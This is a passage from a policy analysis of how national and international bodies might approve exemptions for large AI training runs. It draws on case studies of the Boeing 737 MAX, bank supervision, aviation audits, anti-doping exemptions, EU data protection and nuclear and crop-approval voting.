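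### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft designs but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, engineers on the company's payroll, called authorised representatives, examine its work on the FAA's behalf. The arrangement saves the agency from hiring thousands of specialists, and the engineers know the aircraft better than outsiders do.

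In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They found four cases in which authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013, for example, one representative agreed to Boeing's plan to present MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".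 Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

The representatives were under pressure too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. The committee's staff called this regulatory capture, meaning the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. A joint review by American and foreign aviation authorities, which the staff cite, offers a less damning explanation. Information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, so hardly anyone could see how dangerous the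 software was.

That explanation does not cover what happened after the first crash. In December 2018 an FAA analysis predicted 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS as it was. The agency let the aircraft keep flying. It had reminded pilots how to respond and expected a software fix by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before the second crash. US airlines operated 74 of the 387 aircraft then in service, so foreign airlines and their passengers bore about four-fifths of the risk. As far as anyone knows, FAA officials did not take this into account. They thought trained pilots could cope, and described the first crash to members of Congress as a one-off.

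Other countries acted first after the second crash:

| March 2019 | Who grounded the aircraft | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody yet (the day of the crash) | – |
| 11 | China, Indonesia | Told other countries that the aircraft could keep flying |
| 12 | Australia, Singapore, Malaysia, Oman, Britain, the European Union | Said it saw no basis for a grounding |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States a few hours later | Grounded the aircraft after seeing new data |

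The FAA at first pointed out that no other authority had given it data that would justify a grounding. In effect, it wanted proof that the aircraft was dangerous, unlike the other authorities, which wanted proof that it was safe. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA changed its mind when Boeing showed it that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage suggested MCAS could have been active.

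The order of the groundings is weaker evidence that the FAA favoured Boeing than it looks. China and Europe have aircraft manufacturers that compete with Boeing, so they had less to lose by acting quickly. Canada had much less at stake in Boeing's success than the United States did, yet it waited almost as long and gave similar reasons. The FAA's decision to keep the aircraft flying after the December forecast is more troubling, because the agency then had its own evidence.

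Foreign regulators had long accepted most of the FAA's findings on American aircraft and checked only selected points themselves. They did much more of their own checking on the 737 MAX. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, but the European regulator did its own review and test flights and did not clear it until 27 January 2021, ten weeks later. It also said it would examine more of the safety-critical systems on future American designs itself. China did not clear the aircraft until December 2021, though its trade dispute with Washington makes that delay hard to interpret. The US Congress also changed the law so that the FAA must now approve the company employees who act on its behalf.

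Foreign regulators have this power only over what crosses their borders, as with import permits under CITES. An AI regulator would be short of qualified assessors, so it would be as tempted as the FAA to rely on company staff. If the hospitals' engineers wrote the safety finding and the regulator only checked that the file was complete, the national approval would be close to self-regulation.

The 737 MAX case can't show whether the FAA would have been stricter with a foreign manufacturer, because no foreign firm submitted the same aircraft. Bank supervision allows a better test, because different supervisors have judged the same banks.

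### Two examiners for the same bank

Many American banks hold a state charter but answer to both state and federal supervisors. Since the mid-1990s, state examiners have usually taken turns inspecting these banks with examiners from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), with 12 or 18 months between inspections. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). The rating covers its capital, the quality of its loans, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market risk.

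*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Banks can normally choose their supervisor by choosing a charter, so banks under strict supervisors may differ from those under lenient ones. Under the rotation, the schedule determines whether state or federal examiners come next. The study compared each bank's ratings under state examiners with its ratings under federal examiners between 1996 and 2010.

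Federal examiners were tougher on banks than state examiners. They made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners then partly reversed these decisions by upgrading more often. After banks' first federal examination, there were about 7 more downgrades than upgrades per hundred banks, and at the next state examination there were about 5 more upgrades than downgrades. Most examinations left the rating unchanged, and the average difference between federal and state ratings was about a third of the normal variation in a bank's rating over time.

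The gap was largest for management, the part of the rating that leaves most to the examiner's judgement. It may also understate the real difference. Some banks began to adjust their accounts in the six months before a federal visit, which would have made the federal ratings look better than they otherwise would. The study covered only healthy banks, but Amit Seru, one of its authors, said the results held when he and his colleagues added banks with ratings of 4 and 5, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

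The later fate of the banks suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh. Banks whose past federal ratings had been worse than their state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap, a typical step up from the average, was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood. Banks' lending also didn't grow more slowly under federal supervision. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these patterns don't prove that lenient supervision caused the failures, since nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random.

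The federal examiners correspond to the international body in an AI treaty, even though they too are American. The study measures what happens when a supervisor is close to the people who gain from leniency and others bear part of the cost. When a state bank fails, for example, the FDIC pays the insured depositors from a national fund.

### The European Central Bank takes over

Europe ran a cross-border test when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 130 euro-area banks on 4 November 2014. The main criterion was size. A bank moved to the ECB if its assets exceeded 30 billion euros or a fifth of its home country's annual output, and most smaller banks stayed with their national supervisors. Each large bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and people from its home supervisor and other euro-area countries.

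Haselmann and colleagues studied German banks that calculate risk with their own models, which the supervisor must approve. For each loan, the bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default. It uses the estimate to calculate a risk weight, which determines how much capital it must hold against the loan. The researchers looked at companies that borrowed from both a large bank and a small one. Since the borrower was the same, any difference in risk weight had to come from the bank, the loan or the supervisor.

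Before the transfer, the large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same borrower. Yet their losses on these loans were 0.6 percentage points higher, so better information about the borrowers can't explain the lower weights. After the transfer, the large banks' weights rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the small banks', and the gap closed. Supervision had become stricter, although the rules were the same for both groups.

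The make-up of the supervisory teams also mattered. Among banks of similar size and complexity, those with fewer supervisors from their own country reported higher risk weights. A broader comparison across the euro area gave a similar result.

The change had drawbacks. The large banks' risk models became worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones among the safer loans, which suggests that the ECB knew less about the banks than their national supervisor had. Large banks also cut their lending to the same company by about 10 percent more than small banks did, and companies that depended on large banks had lower sales and employed fewer people. Some of the riskiest lending moved to small banks, which the national supervisor still oversaw. If a treaty sent only the largest training runs to an international body, developers could similarly avoid its review by planning runs just below the threshold.

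*Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison to loan records from 15 European countries between 2012 and 2017. It also reports that central supervision affects how much banks lend and how much risk they take. It considers supervisors' skills, resources and incentives, and the quality of national institutions, as possible causes.

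### Why local supervisors were lenient

The evidence is against the most favourable explanation for national regulators' leniency, which is that they know local firms better. A state examiner might give a bank a good rating because he knows that its odd-looking loans are safe. But the lenient ratings came before trouble in the United States, and the low risk weights went with higher losses in Germany. Local knowledge is still valuable, as the decline in the German risk models shows, but national supervisors seem to have had more of it and been less willing to act on it.

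Agarwal and colleagues tested several other explanations by asking where the gap between state and federal ratings was widest:

| A change of one standard deviation in this direction | How much wider the gap became |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | About 50 percent |
| A larger bank | About 30 percent |
| Fewer state examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25 percent |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20 percent |
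| Less spending on training examiners | About 10 percent |

Concern for local jobs had the largest effect. State examiners became more lenient when the economy was weak, which is when banks most need strict supervision. A lack of resources also contributed. The researchers treat a later job in finance as a sign of skill, so the third row suggests that less skilled examiners were more lenient. That row also counts against the "revolving door" explanation, that officials go easy on banks that might hire them. Measures of corruption in state government did not explain the gap either. The effect of bank size is ambiguous, because a large bank employs more people, pays its state supervisor higher fees and is harder to understand.

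The German results, however, fit capture better than concern for the economy. Haselmann and colleagues found that the national supervisor favoured large banks, which have the money and staff to build relationships with their supervisors. They found no sign that it favoured banks in difficulty, as it should have done if it had wanted to protect jobs.

The two studies may disagree because they cover different banks. The American banks were mostly small and had little power. In 1996, average assets in the larger of the two groups were about 95 million dollars. The German banks that moved to ECB supervision were among the largest in the country. Leading AI developers have more in common with those German banks, and with Boeing, so the finding that capture played no part in American state supervision gives little reassurance about how national regulators would treat them.

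### Regulators that were hard on their own firms

National regulators sometimes refuse domestic companies. In 1960 an American company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better safety data despite pressure from the company. Doctors then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and the company withdrew its application.

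Japan's nuclear regulator, created after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, kept many reactors shut for years although ministers wanted them back in service. In 2024 it refused to let one restart. China has been harsh with some of its most successful technology companies. In November 2020 its regulators stopped the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, and in 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for twenty months. It also proposed $9.3 million in penalties over faulty wing parts on the company's aircraft, though that is a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX.

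In most of these cases, the harm would have been domestic. American children would have suffered from thalidomide, and Japanese towns from another reactor accident. Chinese leaders saw Ant as a risk to the country's own financial system and perhaps to their authority. The model predicts this, because a country that would suffer most of the harm has nearly the same incentives as the whole world.

Regulators can make lenient decisions even under strict rules. Switzerland requires its largest banks to hold more capital than the international minimum, because a failure could overwhelm the state's finances. Yet in 2017 its supervisor granted Credit Suisse substantial relief from those requirements. The bank collapsed in 2023, and a parliamentary inquiry later criticised the concession. An exemption from a training moratorium is the same kind of concession, because a regulator relaxes the rule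 for one firm while the written rule stays strict.

### Developers as strategic assets

National regulators have mixed incentives on AI. A catastrophe caused by an American or Chinese model would probably also hurt the country where it was trained, and a regulator that believed this would refuse the most dangerous runs without any foreign pressure. Regulators would be more tempted to approve runs with moderate risks that fall mostly on other countries. For example, a model that is good at breaking into computer networks might do limited damage in a country with strong defences but a great deal in one without them.

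Strategic rivalry makes this problem worse for AI than for banking. A bank supervisor might ignore foreign losses, but a government that sees AI as a contest may count a rival's loss as a gain. Bessent's argument about the American lead would also give American regulators a reason to favour domestic firms, and Chinese officials could reason the same way. State bank examiners were most lenient when unemployment was high, and an AI regulator might be most lenient just after a rival announced a breakthrough.

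The risk of favouritism is greater when regulators rely on judgement, as a regulator of AI would in almost every case. State and federal examiners differed most in such cases. Written rules don't give much protection either. In a draft review of MCAS written between the two crashes, the FAA found that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

Some applicants would benefit more from favouritism than others. The hospitals want a diagnostic model with little military value, and their government would lose little by refusing them. A leading laboratory that supplies its government with military software would have far more influence. A regulator could therefore be impartial towards most applicants but biased in the few cases that matter most to other countries.

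None of this evidence shows how large the bias would be in AI exemptions. The banking figures describe ratings and risk weights, and nobody can convert them into a number of wrongly approved training runs. Even a future record of exemptions might mislead, because a regulator that approved 90 percent of domestic requests and 60 percent of foreign ones might have received safer requests from domestic firms. The bank studies could separate bias from real differences in risk because different supervisors judged the same bank or the same borrower. To do the same for AI, regulators from two countries would have to assess the same applications without knowing each other's answers.

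## Can international oversight correct biased national approvals?

A treaty could leave the first decision to national regulators and still guard against domestic bias. Defenders of national approval suggest that an international body could either audit each regulator and report on its weaknesses or override its bad decisions. States already accept audits in aviation, banking and nuclear safety, and overrides in sport and data protection. However, none of these systems has to catch a mistake within the six weeks that the hospitals' training run would take.

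### How aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards that national authorities apply to airlines, airports and aircraft makers. Its auditors have checked those authorities since 1999 and had visited or reviewed 187 of the 193 member states by the end of 2024. ICAO says it audits governments' oversight, not the companies directly.

The auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. If the state can't provide enough evidence on a question, the auditors mark it "not satisfactory". ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the formula for the score:

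score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A state that builds no aircraft can skip the questions on aircraft design. If 700 questions apply to a country and it satisfies the auditors on 630, it scores 90. Every question counts equally towards the overall score, although ICAO calculates a separate one for the questions that matter most to safety. Each question also belongs to one of eight elements of oversight:

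| What the auditors look for | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| An aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| An authority with clear duties, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Proper checks before granting licences and approvals | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance of those who hold them | 58.6 | 63.1 |
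| Action on safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five elements, which cover what a state has set up, rose by almost 10 points on average, compared with less than 4 for the last three, which cover how it uses its powers. Governments apparently find it easier to pass laws and train staff than to confront an airline. An AI regulator under audit would probably also improve its manuals well before it made tougher decisions.

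Aviation authorities also grant exemptions from their own rules, and the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how they do it. It found that 35 percent of states had difficulty managing these exemptions. Common faults were a lack of criteria, poor review of the risk assessment behind a request, and a failure to attach conditions. Auditors of an AI regulator could look for the same faults without judging any particular model.

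The scores seem to reflect safety. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that fatality rates fell as compliance with ICAO's standards rose, regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, along with links to GDP and population. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described an earlier ICAO analysis that linked regional accident rates to weak oversight.

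These are correlations, however. A well-run state is likely to have both a competent regulator and good airlines, so the regulator may not be the reason its passengers are safe. ICAO credits the worldwide fall in fatal accidents to its audits together with better technology and other measures. The studies also compare countries across the whole range of scores, so they provide little evidence about the difference between two regulators that both score above 90, as those of both leading AI states probably would.

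### What a warning costs

ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" when auditors find an immediate danger because a state lets someone use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements. ICAO sends the technical details to every member state and lists the country publicly, and the country must report regularly on its progress. According to ICAO (2025), auditors identified eleven such concerns between 2022 and 2024. At the end of that period, nine were open, including one from 2018. They were in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

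ICAO cannot ground an airline, so pressure comes from other governments. The United States rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and restricts the airlines of countries that fail, according to Aviation Week. It downgraded Thailand in 2015, the year ICAO's auditors identified a significant safety concern there. Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017, but its airlines could not start or expand services to the United States until the US restored its top rating in April 2025 (Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025)).

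The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, applies more direct pressure. Experts from other countries evaluate each member's laws and, separately, how well they work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses may go on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan to fix them. The worst cases go on a "black list", and FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against some of them.

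Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but banks treat customers from a listed country as riskier. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. In a 2016 study of payment messages between banks, Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a milder effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments and little sign of an effect on trade. These estimates are uncertain because a country often joins the list when investors already have other reasons to leave.

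A public list of lax AI regulators could work in a similar way if cloud companies and chip exporters took it seriously. But listing a regulator for leniency towards one favoured laboratory would hurt every developer in the country, including the hospitals. That leniency might not even get the regulator listed. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the country stayed off the grey list because most of its other ratings were good. A regulator that was strict with 95 applicants and lenient with the five that mattered most could stay off the list for the same reason.

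### Good scores before two disasters

ICAO audited the United States in 2007 and scored it 91, against a world average of 56. Robert Sturgell, acting head of the FAA, said the results showed that "our priorities are in the right place", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008). The audit covered airworthiness, which includes the approval of new aircraft designs.

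The next audit took place in July 2024. ICAO therefore had no recent findings on the FAA when the agency certified the 737 MAX in 2017, nor when two of the aircraft crashed over the following two years. Scores can go out of date in much less time. Among ICAO's repeat audits between 2014 and 2024, 50 gave a country a higher score than before, by an average of 21 points, and 39 gave a lower one, by an average of 15. AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit* reported that Canada's score fell from 95 in 2005 to 64 in a later audit. The country's regulator and airlines replied that the auditors had examined oversight and that Canadian flights were still among the safest in the world. That may be true, but then a high score wouldn't have proved the flights safe either.

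A timely audit might have helped with the 737 MAX. ICAO requires states to supervise anyone who performs safety checks on the aviation authority's behalf, as Boeing's own engineers did for the FAA. Auditors could have found that this supervision was weak in general, but they would have been very unlikely to find the faulty software. The 2024 audit of the United States involved 12 auditors and 790 questions, according to the Express Tribune, and only nine days on site, according to ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*. If every question applied, each auditor had to answer about seven a day, in a country where more than 8,000 people and organisations are authorised to do such checks.

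The Americans also had time to prepare. They started in January 2023, held mock audits with their own qualified auditors and worked on weak points before ICAO's team arrived. This probably improved American oversight, but it also meant ICAO's auditors saw the system at its best.

The IAEA reviews nuclear regulators, but only when their governments invite it. A team of senior regulators from other countries spends about two weeks comparing the regulator's work with the agency's safety standards, then makes recommendations that the government is free to reject. A team that visited Japan in 2007 praised the legal framework and considered the regulator effectively independent, even though it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team did suggest that the law should make this independence clearer. A commission of the Japanese parliament later blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster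 on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator.

A good audit result shows that a regulator has the means to make sound decisions, which many regulators lack. It gives little assurance about a particular decision, especially one in which the government has a strong interest. The leading states would also have some influence over the auditors. ICAO depends on staff lent by governments, including those of the United States and China, and ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* criticised the programme's reliance on such staff and on unstable funding. States can delay audits too. ICAO postponed ten of its activities between 2022 and 2024 at the request of the state concerned.

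### Reversing a medical exemption in sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) can reverse individual exemptions. An athlete with attention deficit disorder, for example, may need methylphenidate, a stimulant banned during competition. The athlete applies to the national anti-doping organisation, where a panel of doctors checks the request against international criteria. The athlete must have a diagnosed condition, the drug must not improve performance beyond what the athlete would achieve in normal health, and there must be no reasonable permitted treatment. The panel normally has 21 days to decide once the application is complete.

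A national exemption that lets an athlete use a banned drug is valid only for national competitions. To use the drug at an international event, the athlete needs the sport's international federation to recognise the exemption, much as a trader in an endangered animal needs both an export and an import permit. If the federation refuses, the athlete or the national anti-doping organisation can ask the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) to review the refusal. WADA can also review any exemption without being asked, and reverse it if it doesn't meet the criteria. The athlete can appeal the reversal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

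This override takes little work to use, because national organisations enter their decisions in a shared database and a few doctors can judge a request from the medical file. A treaty could give an international AI body the same access to each regulator's decisions and the same right to choose which ones to review. But reviewing a large training run would take a team of specialists several weeks and require access to secret code and data.

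When WADA withdraws an exemption, the athlete's earlier results stand. This is fair to an athlete who trusted the national panel, and the harm to competitors is limited. If an international body cancelled the hospitals' exemption after training had finished, they could also argue that they had followed the rules in good faith, but the model would already exist.

### The Irish regulator and its peers

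The European Union has a stronger override for data protection. A company operating across the Union deals mainly with one lead regulator, in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland, which gains jobs and tax revenue from them. This resembles national approval because one country's regulator makes decisions that affect people in all the others.

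The lead regulator must send its draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists of the national regulators and the EU's data protection supervisor. The board normally has one month to settle the dispute, or two if the case is complex, with a short extension if it can't reach the required majority. The lead regulator must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

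The board has used this power against Ireland several times:

| Case and date of the final decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach, 2020 | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, personalised advertising, 2023 | About €46 million to €59 million | €390 million |
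| Facebook, data transfers to the United States, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

In the advertising case, the Irish regulator and the board also disagreed about the law. The regulator had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to process their data for personalised advertising, but the board rejected it. Later in 2023 the EU's highest court took a similarly narrow view of what data processing a contract can justify. The regulator also challenged the board's order to investigate Meta further in court, and lost in January 2025.

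These outcomes are consistent with a regulator favouring firms its country depends on, but they don't prove it. The Irish regulator may have read the law differently, and regulators elsewhere had little to lose by demanding higher fines from companies based in Dublin. Whatever the reason, the override corrected decisions that an audit of the Irish regulator's staff and procedures would probably not have changed.

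The correction was very slow. Campaigners complained about Meta's advertising in May 2018, and the final decision came in January 2023. Most of that time passed before the case reached the board, which had to wait for Ireland to write a draft decision before it could overrule it. The EU has since adopted deadlines for such investigations, but they still allow a year or more.

Meta could go on processing data while the regulators argued, so it gained from every month of delay. In an exemption system, delay would instead protect other countries, provided the treaty barred the hospitals from training until the dispute was over. Other countries would lose that protection if the national approval took effect at once and the override came later.

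### Ten wrong approvals in a hundred

Suppose a national regulator approves 100 training runs in a year, and 10 of these approvals are wrong. After the year ends, international auditors pick 20 of the files at random and re-examine them. If they recognise every error they see, they should expect to find

20 × 10/100 = 2 wrong approvals.

They could easily be unlucky. The chance that all ten errors lie outside the sample is

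(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095,

so in about one year out of ten the regulator would get a clean report. Even if the auditors found exactly two errors, they couldn't say much about the total. With the usual 95 percent confidence, the regulator might have made anywhere from 2 to 29 wrong approvals.

Timing is a worse problem, because most runs would finish before the auditors report. If the regulator spreads its approvals evenly over the year, and each run starts on the day it is approved and takes six weeks, about 88 of the 100 runs will have finished when the auditors arrive. If the auditors then need four weeks to re-examine the files, about 96 will have finished by the time they report. Of the two errors they expect to find, an average of 0.08 would involve a run that could still be stopped, or about one run every 13 years.

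| Which files the international body examines, and when | Wrong approvals it finds | Wrongly approved runs it can stop before they finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random, after the year ends | 2 | 0.08 |
| 20 at random, before training | 2 | 2 |
| The 20 riskiest, before training, if they include 6 of the errors | 6 | 6 |
| All 100, before training | 10 | 10 |

Real auditors would miss some errors, which would lower every figure in the table. They could stop a run only if they had the power to override the national approval.

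Review after training can still reveal a pattern of favouritism, and a regulator that knows auditors will reopen a fifth of its files has a reason to be careful with all of them. The treaty could make this review more effective by requiring developers to keep the finished model on secured servers, with no outside access, until the audit ended, so that auditors could order its deletion before it spread. This would help if the main danger was misuse by customers. It would not prevent theft during the audit, or stop a government that wanted the model for itself from keeping it.

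For runs that could do serious damage, the review therefore has to come before training. If the objection period lasted four weeks, as in the EU, the hospitals could start training on day 70, or around day 100 if there was a simple dispute. The international body could save time by choosing which applications to review as they arrived and assessing them at the same time as the national institute. It would then delay training only when the two disagreed.

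If the international body reviewed only the riskiest fifth of applications, national regulators would still make most decisions and the extra work would be manageable. However, the regulators would have to report every application honestly, and the international body would have to choose which ones to review, because a biased regulator would describe a training run by a laboratory it favours as routine.

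## Consensus, qualified majority or silence

Under joint approval, the other governments vote on each exemption request, so the system doesn't depend on one regulator being honest about its riskiest applications. How often and how quickly they approve requests depends on how many governments must agree and on what happens to a request when too few do.

### The arithmetic of consent

Suppose each state would consent to 95 percent of requests and decides independently of the others. The chance that all n states consent is then 0.95^n. Two states would both consent about 90 percent of the time (0.95² = 0.9025), but twenty would all consent only about 36 percent of the time. Each additional state with a veto blocks one in twenty of the requests that would otherwise have passed, which supports MIRI's preference for a small council.

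A two-thirds rule changes the result completely. Among twenty states it requires 14 votes, and with the same 95 percent chance of consent a request would fail about once in 30,000 times. The two rules also differ greatly for more contentious requests:

| Chance that each state consents | Both of two states agree | All of twenty agree | At least 14 of twenty agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 36% | More than 99.9% |
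| 80% | 64% | 1% | 91% |
| 70% | 49% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 50% | 25% | About one in a million | 6% |

In a council of two, a two-thirds rule is the same as consensus, since one vote is only half.

Under a silence procedure, a request passes unless a state objects before a deadline. Suppose each of twenty states fails to consent to 5 percent of requests: it objects to 1 percent and doesn't answer 4 percent. If all twenty had to consent explicitly, 36 percent of requests would pass. If silence counted as consent, about 82 percent (0.99^20) would pass, with no change in any government's position.

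### Why real votes are different

States will often refuse the same requests because they read the same technical report. If all twenty refused the same 5 percent of requests, the other 95 percent would pass by consensus. If each refused a different 5 percent, none would pass, because every request would have one state against it.

Some governments also vote the same way whatever the request. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) analysed votes from 2003 to 2015. In the final round of voting, Austria and Croatia opposed every crop and the Netherlands supported every one. A statistical model that used only the identity of the voting country scored 0.44 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. Adding the type of crop, its use, its new trait, where the developer was based and the year raised the score only to 0.47. Reapplying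 is useless against a government that always votes no, whereas if votes were random, an applicant with a 36 percent chance each time could expect to succeed by about the third attempt.

Bargaining can change a state's vote even when evidence can't. Smart and colleagues note that EU governments trade votes across subjects and expect favours in return. The voting rule affects how much each state can demand. Under consensus, the last state to hold out can demand the most. Under a two-thirds rule, an exemption's sponsor can stop bargaining once it has 14 of 20 votes and ignore the other six states, even if they would suffer most from an accident.

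### Consensus: nuclear trade with India

Exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, to set common rules for nuclear trade. From 1992 its rules barred most nuclear sales to India, because India had not opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. The United States wanted an exemption for India, and all 45 members had to agree. If each member had been 95 percent likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance of unanimous agreement would have been about 10 percent.

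In August 2008 Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised concerns, and almost half of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's members proposed about 50 amendments between them, according to the peace organisation WILPF. Yet the group adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September, at the end of a three-day meeting in Vienna (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *Public statement*, 2008).

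The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that the six governments led calls for nuclear trade to end if India tested another bomb, and for a ban on selling it technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can produce material for weapons. India insisted on an exemption without such conditions. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied foreign officials by phone throughout the meeting, and one diplomat told Reuters that "a lot of us felt pressured".

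Austria, Ireland and New Zealand apparently resisted the longest. Pacific Forum (2019) names only Austria and Ireland as the last holdouts, and says China reportedly encouraged them and called for another round of talks. President Bush reportedly phoned President Hu Jintao before the third day. The Chinese delegation stayed away that day, and after three hours the German chair announced a consensus. Under consensus, a government can let a proposal pass without supporting it.

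The holdouts won some concessions. India's foreign minister repeated India's pledge not to test on 5 September, and the exemption cites his statement as part of its basis. Members also agreed to report certain sales to each other and to meet if one of them thought it necessary. Rediff reported that an earlier draft had provided for India's "participation" in decisions on changing the group's rules, and that the final version reduced this to consultation. The holdouts received only informal assurances on enrichment and reprocessing. A diplomat told the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) that no member currently intended to sell India equipment for either, and that several governments had put this on record in their own statements.

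Some states wanted India's exemption to end trade automatically after a nuclear test, but they did not get this. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption void, while Indian officials believed they had secured lasting access to the market. "One of the two parties is wrong", the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) commented. The vague wording helped everyone agree but left room for a dispute later.

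India would have the advantage in that dispute. Individual countries could stop their own sales, but one friendly member could prevent the group from cutting off trade, because that requires consensus. The same rule that let any one member keep the ban in force until 6 September 2008 has since let any one member keep the exemption. MIRI's carve-outs have the same weakness.

### Qualified majority: modified crops in Europe

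The European Union votes on genetically modified crops by qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population. The European Food Safety Authority first assesses the crop. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then proposes a decision, and national representatives vote on it in a standing committee and, if necessary, in an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the result is "no opinion" and the Commission decides.

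A "no opinion" result was meant to be rare. In 2012 only 82 of 1,946 votes in the EU's standing committees ended that way, about 4 percent, according to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015). For genetically modified crops it was the normal result. The Commission said that states had never reached a qualified majority for or against under the 2003 law. Smart and colleagues counted one qualified majority in 61 ballots at the first stage and none in 57 at the second.

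Even strong opposition may not be enough to reject a proposal. In an informal vote in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed a type of maize, five supported it and four abstained, but the result was "no opinion". Abstentions make deadlock likely because they don't help either side reach 65 percent of the population. France and Italy each abstained in at least 40 percent of the first-stage votes that Smart and colleagues studied. If Germany had abstained with both of them, the remaining countries would have held only 59 percent of the population, which is below the threshold in the 2014 rules.

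The Commission then usually approves the crop for import. Until 2011 it had to adopt its own proposal when governments reached no decision. Now it has some discretion, but it must answer applicants within a reasonable time. It says it has been unable to justify an EU-wide ban on products that the food safety authority considers safe. It has been slower to approve crops for cultivation in Europe. The maize that 19 governments opposed still had no cultivation permit in April 2015.

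In a recent example, the two committees reached no opinion on a modified soybean on 27 April and 2 June 2026, and the Commission renewed its permit on 29 June, nine weeks after the first vote. In a non-binding resolution, *Genetically modified soybean MON 87705* (2026), the European Parliament asked the Commission to repeal the decision and repeated its demand that the Commission not authorise such products without a qualified majority of states in favour. On 21 October Parliament passed another non-binding resolution, by 442 votes to 196, objecting to the renewal of another soybean's permit. It was Parliament's thirty-first such objection since the 2024 elections (Votemap's *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*).

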